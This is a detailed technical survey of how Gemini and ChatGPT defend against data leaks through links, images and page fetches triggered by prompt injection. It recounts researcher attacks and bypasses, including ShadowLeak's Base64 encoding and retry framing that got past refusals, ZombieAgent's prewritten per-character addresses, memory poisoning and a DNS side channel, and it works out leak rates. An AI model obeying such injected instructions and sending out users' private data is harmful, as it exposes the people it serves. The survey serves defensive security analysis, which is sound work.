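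It is harder to tell how widely Google applies the rule. In October 2025, Google declined to fix a reported leak that took one click on a link and, according to Checkmarx, replied that a fix was not feasible. Checking where a link came from is such a fix, so at that time the check either wasn't running in the affected feature or let the link through.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists URL sanitization among Gemini's deterministic defences, but does not describe the rule Gemini uses to sanitize links. A central policy engine holds the settings for link rules, user confirmations and limits on which tools Gemini may use in sequence, and engineers can change those settings without retraining a model. When a new attack appears, they can quickly block it by its text pattern. This is useful in an emergency, but a reworded attack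 may not match the pattern, which is also a weakness of Microsoft's fix in the Azure playground.

Gavish also says Google measures each defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the defence on and then off. He publishes no success rates from these tests, so outsiders have to rely on what researchers find.

### Page fetches outside the link rules

Researchers at the security company Tenable found in April 2025 that Google's output rules did not cover every request Gemini could make. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (September 2025) reports that Gemini no longer displayed outside images, sent Markdown links through a google.com address, cut off suspicious answers and sometimes refused to reply. The researchers looked instead at the browsing tool, which Gemini uses to open and summarise web pages.

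Tenable's researchers first told Gemini to send the user's saved information to an outside site, but this failed because Gemini recognised the request as suspicious. However, its "Show thinking" feature, which displays the model's working to the user, revealed the form of the internal command that opens a page. When the researchers wrote their instruction in that form, Gemini replaced a placeholder in the address with the test user's saved details and opened the page, which sent the details to Tenable's server. An actual attack would also have needed a way to get the instruction to Gemini, for example through a web page.

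Gemini did not ask the user for confirmation, and it did not have to show any link or image. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the company's formal advisory, notes that the protections against Markdown leaks do not apply to the browsing interface. It gives this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Tenable reports the flaw |
| 17 April | Google classifies it as an "Abuse Risk" |
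| 5 June | Google assigns a severity rating |
| 12 June | Google awards a bounty |
| 18 June | Google says it has fixed the flaw |
| 19 June | Tenable confirms that the attack no longer works |

Google published its account of Gemini's layered defences on 13 June, five days before it fixed the browsing tool. The account was accurate about images and links in answers, but a reader could easily have concluded that all of Gemini's outbound channels were secured.

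Tenable says only that Google "now prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections." Google may have added a check on where each link came from, a stricter classifier or something else. A check on the link's origin would have stopped this attack, because Gemini had inserted details into the address that reached Tenable's server. Anthropic applies a related rule to the pages that Claude fetches.

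Tenable found two more link-related flaws in other parts of Gemini. One was in a version that personalised its answers with the user's search history. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) explains that a malicious website could add searches to a visitor's history without the visitor noticing. The site's code started a Google search, waited just long enough for Google to record it, and cancelled the move to the results page. Gemini later followed the recorded searches as instructions and showed a link with the user's saved information in its address. The information leaked only if the user clicked the link. Google withdrew that version of the model.

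The other flaw was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises technical logs for Google's cloud customers. Anyone who can send a request to a customer's public service can write text into its logs, and Tenable used this to make a summary show a phishing link. In response, Google stopped making links clickable in any log summary. This is a minor inconvenience, because an engineer can still copy an address by hand.

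These cases seem to conflict with the findings of another security company. WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* reports that Gemini stopped every automatic leak, and every leak needing only a click, that the researchers considered. Most likely, the companies examined different parts of Gemini, and a rule in one part did not protect the others. Google's newer products have had the same problem. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data exfiltration through prompt injection as a "known issue" in Antigravity, its coding tool. Researchers could not claim a reward for reporting it, and Google was still working on a fix.

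### A few characters at a time

Google concedes that its provenance check leaves open low-bandwidth channels, which carry only a little information per request. An attacker can write many complete addresses into an email, so that they all pass the check, and have the model choose which one to show. Its choice conveys the information, so it never has to alter an address. Rehberger discusses this kind of leak in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, since OpenAI's check, though different, has the same problem.

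Leaking Dana's four-digit door code, 4471, this way would be slow. If the email contains ten addresses, one for each digit, Gemini can reveal the first digit by showing the fifth address, which stands for 4. A choice among *n* addresses reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, so ten addresses reveal about 3.3 bits, while the whole code contains about 13.3. To get all four digits, the attacker needs either four clicks and 40 addresses, ten for each position, or one click and 10,000 addresses. An email with 10,000 links would be conspicuous, and few people would click four odd links in a row.

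This method can leak very small secrets, though it is hopeless for a document or a long password. With two addresses, an attacker can learn whether Dana's mailbox contains a message from a particular law firm. If the assistant fetches pages by itself, the attacker could collect the digits of the door code in four quick requests without Dana clicking anything. Limiting how many addresses Gemini may open from one email would reduce this considerably, but would somewhat inconvenience users who want Gemini to read a newsletter full of links.

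The check can't catch a leak that doesn't involve a URL. In WithSecure's demonstration, an injected email made Gemini show the user confidential information as an "activation code" and ask them to submit it. The attack works only if the user trusts Gemini enough to send the data out themselves, but people do type in codes when a familiar assistant tells them to.

*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a route Miggo Security found that needed no such help. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Gemini acted on them only when the victim asked it an ordinary question about the week's meetings. It then summarised the victim's private meetings for a day, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Many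 companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event and read the summary.

Google has since fixed this flaw. Its June 2025 post had said that Gemini asks the user to confirm some actions, such as deleting a calendar event. In Miggo's attack, Gemini created an event without asking.

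## ChatGPT: checking links against a public web index

ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. No conversation can influence the crawler's record, whereas Google's provenance check compares an address with the sources in the conversation. OpenAI explained the rule in January 2026, nearly three years after researchers first reported the image leak, and it tried several weaker rules in between.

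### From "won't fix" to url_safe

Rehberger reported the image flaw to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, shortly after Samoilenko demonstrated it. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme then, so they corresponded by email. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI told him that displaying Markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* gives the outcome as "won't fix".

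The flaw could leak more data than fits in a web address. At the time, ChatGPT had plugins, add-ons from other companies that could create documents, diagrams or videos. In September 2023 Rehberger used injected instructions to make ChatGPT save the whole conversation through one of these plugins, which returned a link to the file. The image then had to leak only that link. He sent OpenAI a draft of this work on 23 September and received an automated reply.

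In November he tried again with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. His GPT asked users for personal details and sent those details out through a hidden image. OpenAI closed his report after two days as "Not Applicable", according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*.

OpenAI changed course in December, adding a check a day after Rehberger had shown the leak working on a consenting victim. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the check. Before the ChatGPT website displayed an image, it sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the website left the image out, so the attacker's server received no request.

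Willison (2023), in *21st December 2023*, welcomed the fix but found it "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains. Users would then have lost every outside image, while url_safe let some through. But outsiders couldn't see the logic of url_safe, which OpenAI kept on its servers, whereas anyone can read a website's Content Security Policy in the browser.

Rehberger tested the check with 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, including the one for *a* but not the one for *d*, and he could find no reason for the difference. Those nine were enough to spell out "hi" to his server, one image at a time. He suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images in an answer, which would have made sending data this way much slower.

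The security company Imperva worked out more of the check's logic while ChatGPT's memory feature was still new. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that the check allowed an address if it had already appeared in the conversation, which is similar to the idea behind Google's provenance check. ChatGPT's browsing tool had the same restriction. However, OpenAI's version had two weaknesses.

- **Partial matches.** The check looked for the address anywhere in the conversation's text, so the beginning of a longer address also passed. An attacker could supply one long address, have ChatGPT cut it off at a chosen point, and read a character from the place where it stopped.
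- **Exceptions for domains.** A bare domain with nothing after it passed even if nobody had mentioned it. An attacker could therefore buy one domain per character, at a dollar or two each. Any subdomain of google.com passed too, as did any address at all on openai.com.

An attacker could also list one complete address per character without using either weakness. Imperva still thought OpenAI was moving in the right direction, because extracting a large amount of data unnoticed had become much harder.

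The website called url_safe to check links, so every other ChatGPT app needed its own code to do the same. The iPhone app didn't have that code in December 2023. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the website to keep answers streaming quickly, and recommended moving it to the server so that it would protect all the apps. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that OpenAI released macOS and Android apps with the original flaw in 2024.

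By then ChatGPT could also store memories, notes about the user that it consults in later conversations. Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could make the macOS app save a memory instructing it to attach a data-carrying image to every answer. After the user visited the page once, the attacker received each message and reply, including those in new chats. He reported this in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the image leak in version 1.2024.247 in September. The fix did not stop web pages from writing memories. Rehberger had reported that problem separately in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one.

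### Domains that always passed

Tenable found in late 2024 that url_safe approved every address on bing.com. This was a serious mistake because each Bing search result links to a tracking address on bing.com, which forwards the visitor to the real site. Any site in Bing's index could therefore be reached through an address that url_safe approved. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service".

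Bing's tracking addresses are fixed, so nobody can add stolen data to them as they could with an ordinary open redirect. Tenable got round this by creating a page for each letter of the alphabet, waiting for Bing to index the pages, and collecting their tracking addresses. To send a word, ChatGPT displayed an image for each of its letters in order.

The image leak was one part of a longer attack. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, explains that ChatGPT uses a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT cannot see the user's memories or earlier messages, so it has little user data to leak if it is hijacked. But ChatGPT later reads SearchGPT's summary as part of the conversation. Tenable put instructions in a blog comment that made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent the next message. A display bug hid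 the added text from the user.

Tenable reported the Bing problem on 10 December 2024 and had asked for an update six times by early March. It published its advisory while the flaw was still open. On 11 July 2025 OpenAI told Tenable that it had improved the link check, but it was replying to another report, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), about links that ran a question as soon as ChatGPT opened. Varonis later found similar links in Copilot. It is unclear whether the improvement also closed the Bing route.

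Rehberger had also found trusted domains and reported several in October 2024. In August 2025 he published one that still worked. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that url_safe trusted windows.net, a domain on which Microsoft's cloud customers can create storage accounts and read the logs of requests to them. Rehberger opened an account and had ChatGPT load an image from it, with the user's data in the image's address. The log recorded the whole address, so the account did not need to contain a program to capture the data.

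Attackers could also steal more than in 2023. ChatGPT had begun to refer to past chats by placing details of recent conversations in the system prompt, where injected instructions could reach them. A malicious PDF could therefore leak things the user had typed weeks earlier.

Rehberger named apache.org as another trusted domain whose logs he could inspect. He asked OpenAI to publish its list of safe domains and to let business customers edit it. Publishing the list would also help attackers, though two research teams had found gaps without it. OpenAI added further protections around August 2025 that stopped the attacks he had shown, according to his later account on Embrace The Red.

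### ShadowLeak and the request from OpenAI's servers

The attacks described so far ended with the user's browser or app requesting an image. Researchers at the security company Radware tested Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages and connected accounts before writing a report. Deep Research opens pages from OpenAI's own servers. In their tests, nothing comparable to url_safe restricted which addresses it could open.

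Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that starts with a single email. A user connects Gmail to ChatGPT and asks Deep Research to go through the day's messages. One message contains hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and look them up on a "compliance" site that the attacker controls. Deep Research adds these details to the site's URL and opens it. The employer's network monitoring does not detect the request.

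Radware's early attempts failed, and the failures show which defences Deep Research did have:

1. A plain instruction to send personal details to an outside address got a refusal. So did a version that presented the instruction as the user's own request.
2. When the researchers pointed the agent to a suspicious address, it searched for the address online instead of opening it. They found the name of the internal tool that opens pages and told the agent to use that.
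3. The tool then worked only some of the time, apparently because of further restrictions on suspicious addresses. Telling the agent to treat failures as connection problems and try again helped.
4. The agent sometimes opened the address but left out the personal details. The researchers told it to encode them first in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and said that this would keep them secure.

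The last version succeeded every time in repeated tests. Radware thinks it worked because the model did the encoding before it called the tool, so the layer that checked the call received only a harmless-looking string. Varonis later suggested the same trick against Copilot.

The restructuring email that worked in half of OpenAI's own tests has the same wording as Radware's, which worked 100% of the time. The difference may come from a different variant of the email or from changes to the model between the two sets of tests. Both rates are too high for an attack that anyone who knows a user's email address can send.

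Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it on 3 September, and Radware made it public later that month. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as provided and would not add anything to it, even when explicitly instructed to.

### ZombieAgent and ready-made addresses

This rule stops ShadowLeak because the attacker cannot know the employee's name in advance and so cannot write the finished address. But on 26 September 2025, Radware reported that it had bypassed the rule with an email that listed a complete, prewritten address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT opened them one after another to spell out what it had found. Radware's *ZombieAgent* points out that ChatGPT never built an address, so it never broke the rule. Rehberger and Imperva had already described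 this method for images.

Requests can arrive out of order, which would scramble the message, so Radware gave each character a separate address for each position in a block. The attacker's server can then put the characters back in order. With a block of ten characters, the email has to list 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits.

OpenAI had also tried to keep injected instructions out of ChatGPT's memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected account such as Gmail, it could not use the memory feature in the same chat, and it could not open an attacker's web addresses from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. A shared file could plant a memory that told ChatGPT to read a certain email, which contained the attacker's web addresses, before answering anything. The researchers also had ChatGPT send out the email addresses in the victim's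 inbox. The attacker's server could then forward the same message to those people, so the attack could spread by itself.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. According to Ars Technica's January 2026 report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, ChatGPT may now open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. An address that appears only in the attacker's email no longer counts as provided.

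In the same report, Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president of threat intelligence, calls guardrails of this kind a quick fix for a specific attack. That fits the rule against adding to addresses, since Radware reported a way around it less than two months after it was introduced. The index rule is broader because it doesn't depend on how the model got the address.

### How the public-index check works

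OpenAI described the general form of the rule on 28 January 2026, in its article on what happens when an agent clicks a link, and in an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The reasoning is that an address which was already public, independently of anyone's conversation, is much less likely to contain a particular user's private data. OpenAI sets out the check as follows:

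1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data, so nothing a user tells ChatGPT can enter the index through it.
2. When ChatGPT is about to retrieve an address automatically, whether for a page or an image, it compares the whole address with those in the index.
3. If the index contains the address, ChatGPT loads it without asking.
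4. If the index doesn't contain the address, OpenAI treats it as unverified. Either the system tells the agent to try a different website, or the user sees a warning and has to decide whether to open the link.

The warning says that OpenAI could not verify the link and that the link may include information from the conversation. It shows the address, with options to copy or open it. A user can spot a leak if a name or phone number is visible in the address. Most people could not read ShadowLeak's encoded string, so the general warning matters more for that kind of leak.

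Addresses that the user enters are an exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats an address in a user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat. This is convenient and mostly harmless, but riskier if the user pastes in text without reading it, as in Samoilenko's original trick.

Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT to summarise her email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to load an image whose address ends in her door code. The crawler has probably never recorded that address, so the image doesn't load. A news article linked in another message loads normally because the crawler has recorded its address. A courier's parcel-tracking link is unique to Dana and appears nowhere on the public web, so ChatGPT either doesn't open it or asks her first.

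Google's provenance check, by contrast, would pass the courier's link because it appears word for word in the email. It would also pass ZombieAgent's list of addresses for the same reason. OpenAI's check is stricter about links in private messages, so links that are personal by design, such as parcel tracking or a document shared with one colleague, can fail. A page published an hour ago may also fail if the crawler hasn't reached it yet.

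In other cases OpenAI's rule is more lenient. Google's check rejects an address that the model remembers from training, with exceptions such as well-known sites, while OpenAI's allows it if the crawler has seen it. OpenAI's check depends only on whether the finished address is in the index, so the model can write such an address itself, which matters for small secrets.

### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites

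OpenAI gives two arguments against permitting only well-known sites. One is that such sites can have open redirects, as Tenable's use of Bing in ChatGPT showed. The other is that people use far more of the web than a short list would cover, so a strict list would produce constant warnings.

Rehberger's windows.net finding suggests another argument for exact matching that OpenAI leaves out. Anyone could rent space on that trusted domain and see the requests sent to their space. The leak needed no redirect, so checking every redirect would not have helped. Matching the full address works regardless of who rents the space, because an address containing a user's chat history would not be in the index.

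The crawler also doesn't evaluate a site's owner. Attackers can publish pages and have them indexed like anyone else, and ChatGPT will then load those pages automatically. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, accurate or free of injected instructions, only that the agent won't quietly leak user data through the address itself.

The false-alarm argument also applies to the index, though less strongly. Users still see a warning for every personal or newly created link they want opened. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens, so outsiders can't compare the index's warning rate with that of a trusted-site list.

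### Where else the check applies

In March 2026 OpenAI called the mechanism Safe Url and described its use in several products. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the check covers navigation and bookmarks. In Deep Research it covers both searches and page visits. A search query, like a web address, can contain private data. If the check detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or instructs the agent to find another way. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator also asked users to confirm some of its actions.

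Canvas, where ChatGPT writes documents and small programs alongside the chat, and ChatGPT Apps, which run inside ChatGPT, use a similar approach. Their programs run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent. An index of addresses alone would not be enough, because a program can contact the outside world in many ways besides loading a page.

Rehberger still worries about adoption, since a check protects only the products whose developers know about it and use it. He has reason to worry, because OpenAI's macOS and Android apps came out without url_safe months after the website had it, and Deep Research had no comparable check when Radware tested it.

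PromptArmor describes a similar gap in OpenAI's developer tools. A company's app may block a malicious answer, so the user never sees the image in it. But when a developer reviews the blocked conversation on OpenAI's platform, the platform formats the Markdown, and the image can load. ChatGPT's protection doesn't help because the developer is looking at a different page.

Data can also leak without using an address that the check could examine. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes one such route, through the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The attacker persuaded the user to paste in a prompt, for example one that promised to unlock premium features. From then on, ChatGPT sent summaries of the user's messages to the attacker's server without warning the user or asking for approval. The researchers note that a custom GPT could contain the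 same instructions, so the user wouldn't have to paste anything.

An outside test of ChatGPT as a whole is more encouraging. *The Framing Gap* (2026) planted instructions in outside content and measured whether an agent holding a secret sent it out. The model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials when accessed directly through OpenAI's programming interface, but in none of 48 valid trials in the ChatGPT product. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they don't credit any particular defence. The link check, the model's instructions or some other filter may have prevented the leaks.

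If the trials were independent, 48 trials without a leak are also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6% (calculated at 95% confidence). The test does support putting protection outside the model, because rewording the model's instructions produced erratic results. A broad ban on revealing the secret in any form reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero, but listing specific forbidden behaviours without the general ban led to leaks in 48.8% of trials.

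### What a choice among known addresses can reveal

Rehberger points out that the method behind ZombieAgent still works in principle against the public-index check, as OpenAI acknowledges in its paper. The attacker must use addresses that the crawler has already recorded. Anyone with a reasonably large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit, and the injected text can specify which page stands for which character. With thousands of pages, each visit can encode more than one character.

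The following figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the model makes no mistakes and the attacker sees every request in order. As with Gemini, each choice among *n* addresses conveys at most log₂ *n* bits. A ten-digit number, such as a phone number, contains log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits.

| Addresses in the index | Bits per fetch | Fetches to leak a ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 10 |
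| 36 | 5.17 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 2 |

To send the number in seven fetches with 36 addresses, the model has to convert it to base 36, which it might get wrong without running code. With 1,024 addresses, it doesn't need to convert the number. A thousand of the addresses can stand for the three-digit groups from 000 to 999, so the model sends three groups and then the last digit.

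The smallest secrets can leak in a single fetch. An attacker who wanted Dana's four-digit door code could publish a page for each of the 10,000 possible codes and wait for the crawler to record them. Under Google's check, the attacker would have to put all 10,000 addresses in the email. Under OpenAI's, the email needs only to describe the pattern, because the model may write the address itself and the index will contain it. The crawler may well not record 10,000 almost identical pages on an unknown site, and OpenAI could refuse to index such sets. Without such a rule, an address that looks public can still carry a secret.

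Larger secrets are safer from a slow channel, unless an assistant can put them behind a short link that needs no login. In his 2023 attack, Rehberger leaked a link rather than the conversation behind it. The diagram plugin's link ended in a random code of eight characters, apparently drawn from capital and small letters and digits. An attacker could leak the code's 47.6 bits, approximately, in ten fetches with 36 addresses or five with 1,024 (arithmetic). If the attacker knew the rest of the link, they could then open the whole file.

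Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same full address more than once in a session, or caching the page for a few minutes so that a second visit never reaches the attacker's server. ChatGPT may already do some of this. When Tenable asked it in 2025 about an address it had already opened, ChatGPT answered without opening the address again.

A ban on repeats does little to protect a ten-digit number. With 36 addresses, the model has 36 choices for the first fetch, 35 for the second, and so on. Seven different addresses in order can convey log₂(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31 × 30), or 35.3 bits. A ten-digit number needs only 33.2 bits, so the ban doesn't force the attacker to use an extra fetch.

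The ban does limit how much data can leak in total. Once the model has visited all 36 addresses, it can send nothing more through them, and the order of all 36 visits conveys log₂ 36!, or about 138 bits. That is enough for 26 random letters and digits, so a typical password or a bank card number would still leak, but a page of text would not. If the requests also arrive in no reliable order, the attacker learns only which addresses the model visited, which is at most 36 bits. That is still enough for a ten-digit number, though sending it could take up to 15 fetches.

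That total assumes the attacker has few addresses. With 1,024, the limit rises to nearly 8,800 bits, or about 1,100 characters of plain text, although leaking that much would take 1,024 fetches. Radware's method gets round the ban more directly by using separate addresses for each position in a block, so no address has to appear twice. A limit that resets each session doesn't stop an attacker who has planted an instruction in the assistant's memory, provided the assistant is allowed to act on it.

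Limiting the number of fetches would force the attacker to get more addresses indexed. Leaking a ten-digit number takes 100,000 indexed addresses with two fetches and ten billion with one. Rehberger's 2023 advice to allow only a few images per answer would have this effect. Users would hardly notice a limit of two or three images in a chat, but the same limit on pages would make Deep Research useless, since it has to read many. A limit on pages from any one little-known site would interfere less, though an attacker can spread pages over several domains. For users who can't accept even this small leak, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which switches off outbound features instead of checking them.

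## ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: switching off outbound features

Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT from sending most of the requests that a link check would otherwise have to judge. OpenAI announced the mode on 13 February 2026 for the versions of ChatGPT that companies, schools and hospitals buy. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams, and says most people don't need it.

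On 4 June OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. It also began recommending the mode for times when a user would accept fewer features in return for stricter limits. Personal users can turn it on in their security settings and switch it off for a single chat. In larger organisations, an administrator can create a Lockdown Mode role and assign people to it. If another of their roles permits something that the Lockdown role restricts, the restriction still applies.

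### What the mode switches off

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature, lists these changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Off | Searching and reading copies of pages that OpenAI has stored |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web | Uploading images and generating new ones |
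| Deep Research | Off | Ordinary search of stored pages |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT browses and acts for the user | Off | No equivalent |
| Programs written in Canvas | The user can't approve network access | Writing and editing in Canvas |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Analysing files the user uploads |

Most of the restrictions in these rows close a channel that researchers had already used or one that works the same way. The original ChatGPT leak used outside images, and ShadowLeak used Deep Research. Downloading a file sends its full address to a server, just as opening a page does.

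Lockdown Mode removes the user's option to let Canvas programs contact the outside world. Ordinarily, ChatGPT asks for consent when a Canvas program tries to do this, and a persuasive injection could lead the user to agree. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it can't offer strong deterministic guarantees for the data.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may train on the user's conversations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026), turning on Lockdown Mode turns off Developer Mode, a setting for people who connect and test their own tools, and vice versa.

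### Why a stored page sends nothing to its publisher

A live request can carry data to a website in the URL, but ChatGPT can read a cached page without sending the site a request. The cached page is a copy that OpenAI's crawler saved earlier, and ChatGPT reads it inside OpenAI's network. The site's log includes the crawler's visit, but that visit came before the conversation and so can't contain anything from it.

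This also closes the slow channel that the public-index check leaves open, in which an attacker learns a small secret, such as Dana's door code, from which of the attacker's indexed pages ChatGPT opens. In Lockdown Mode, a hidden instruction might still make ChatGPT choose the page that stands for her code, but ChatGPT would open OpenAI's copy, so the attacker's log would show no new request.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that ChatGPT can't retrieve a page if OpenAI has no copy of it. The user has to paste in the text, upload the document or find another source. The protection depends on this restriction. If a missing page triggered the crawler, an attacker could put the secret in an address nobody had ever visited and wait for the crawler to request it.

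The crawler's schedule could conceivably leak a smaller amount of data. OpenAI says that how often it refreshes a page depends partly on the page's popularity, but doesn't specify how it measures popularity. If requests from ChatGPT users counted, an attacker could watch for the crawler to return sooner than usual, though this signal would be slow and noisy.

Search queries can leak data too, since a live search sends words chosen by the user or the model to a search provider. OpenAI's stored index reduces this exposure, although the details depend on how an organisation configures its workspace. Some regulated customers have offline search by default without the rest of Lockdown Mode.

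Stored pages are a poor substitute for the live web in some kinds of work, such as following today's news or proving in a legal case what a page said on a certain day. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a given page by a certain time, and a result may not show when the crawler copied it. New pages, obscure sites, pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers may be missing.

### What can still get out

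In Lockdown Mode, injected instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. If Dana asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, hidden text in the file could make ChatGPT leave out the penalty clause. No data would leak, but she might sign the contract without knowing about the penalty.

OpenAI now describes the mode less confidently than it did at first. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February description, which said the mode worked by "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker. The current help page replaces "deterministically preventing" with "limiting". OpenAI now adds that it can't guarantee that no data will leak, because enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques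 may still let data out.

Lockdown Mode might not have stopped data leaking through a hidden, unforeseen channel that Check Point found in ChatGPT's code environment. The channel used DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Looking up a name can send a query to a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can collect data written into the names being looked up. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reports that OpenAI patched the flaw on 20 February 2026, a week after it announced Lockdown Mode. The mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, and nothing on the list of disabled features obviously covers a DNS lookup made during that analysis.

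Links that the user clicks aren't on the list either, so a one-click leak may still be possible. The user would presumably still see OpenAI's ordinary warning about unverified links, since Lockdown Mode adds to the existing protections. But a warning is weaker protection than blocking the request, because the user can still choose to open the link.

### Apps and the administrator's choices

Apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services such as email, file storage and calendars, are the largest exception to Lockdown Mode. OpenAI treats them differently for individuals and organisations.

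When the mode launched on personal accounts in June, ChatGPT could use data that OpenAI had already copied from a connected service, but it couldn't query the service live or change anything in it. This rule also blocked Finances in ChatGPT and the shopping agent. Under the vaguer rule now on the help page, the mode blocks live access and changes "when those actions conflict with its security protections".

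Administrators of larger workspaces choose which apps, and which actions within each app, people in Lockdown Mode may use. OpenAI gives them this control because some essential work depends on apps. The mode doesn't automatically disable every app in these workspaces, so an administrator who assigns the Lockdown role without reviewing the apps may leave a way for data to leak.

OpenAI sorts the choices by risk:

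- **Not recommended:** any action in an untrusted app, and any action that changes something in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result.
- **Use with caution:** reading from a trusted app, changing something in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result, and searching sources that the administrator has had indexed.

Reading from an untrusted app is risky because the app's operator receives the query, and an injection can put private data in it. With a trusted app, the concern is who else can see the result. The Gemini calendar attack used Google's own service, but the attacker could read the new event. To apply OpenAI's advice in that case, an administrator would have had to check the company's calendar-sharing settings as well as the app.

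Even reading from a trusted app carries risk, because it brings in private data that another channel might then leak. Indexed sources carry the same risk, although ChatGPT can search them without contacting the outside service. OpenAI's compliance logs let eligible administrators see which apps people used and what data they shared, but only afterwards.

### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI introduced its "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. They mark some network-connected features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex whose risks, in OpenAI's view, the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. The label has a shield icon with an exclamation mark, usually with an explanation of the risk. OpenAI's example is the screen where a developer gives Codex internet access.

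A label doesn't limit the requests the model can make once the user turns the feature on. It also appears before the assistant has read any malicious page, so it can't help the user catch a particular attack. OpenAI's link warning, by comparison, appears when an address has failed a check, and it shows the user that address.

OpenAI leaves the choice to users because some will accept the risk to use the feature. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labelled features as optional early access, outside the standard warranties that cover its generally available services. A customer who turns one on therefore takes on some of the risk that OpenAI would otherwise bear. OpenAI intends to remove a label once safeguards have improved enough for general use.

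### Codex: off by default, then a list

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, which has its own settings. OpenAI added internet access to the cloud version of Codex on 3 June 2025 but left it off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts with full internet access download whatever the project needs before the agent takes over. Many tasks therefore need no connection while the agent is working.

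A developer who turns access on can start with an empty list and add domains, start with the ready-made "Common dependencies" list, or allow every domain. A separate setting limits the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information, and blocks request types that upload or change it. In OpenAI's example of an attack, a bug report contains a command that uploads the project's latest commit message to an outside server. Either restriction would stop it, because the server isn't on the ready-made list and the command uses an upload request.

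The ready-made list covers 71 domains from which programmers commonly download software. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, thought OpenAI's general approach sensible but worried that any of the 71 might offer a way to leak data. Within a week, Rehberger found that azure.com did, because anyone can rent a server in Microsoft's cloud and give it a name under that domain. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* reports that instructions in a bug report made Codex download and run a program that connected to his rented server. This gave him control of the machine Codex was working on, including the code and any secrets stored there.

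Rehberger reported this on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable". In May 2026 the list still had 71 entries, including azure.com, google.com and apache.org. Google hosts user-written scripts under google.com, and a script of this kind received data in the Bard attack. Rehberger had named apache.org as a domain whose logs he could read.

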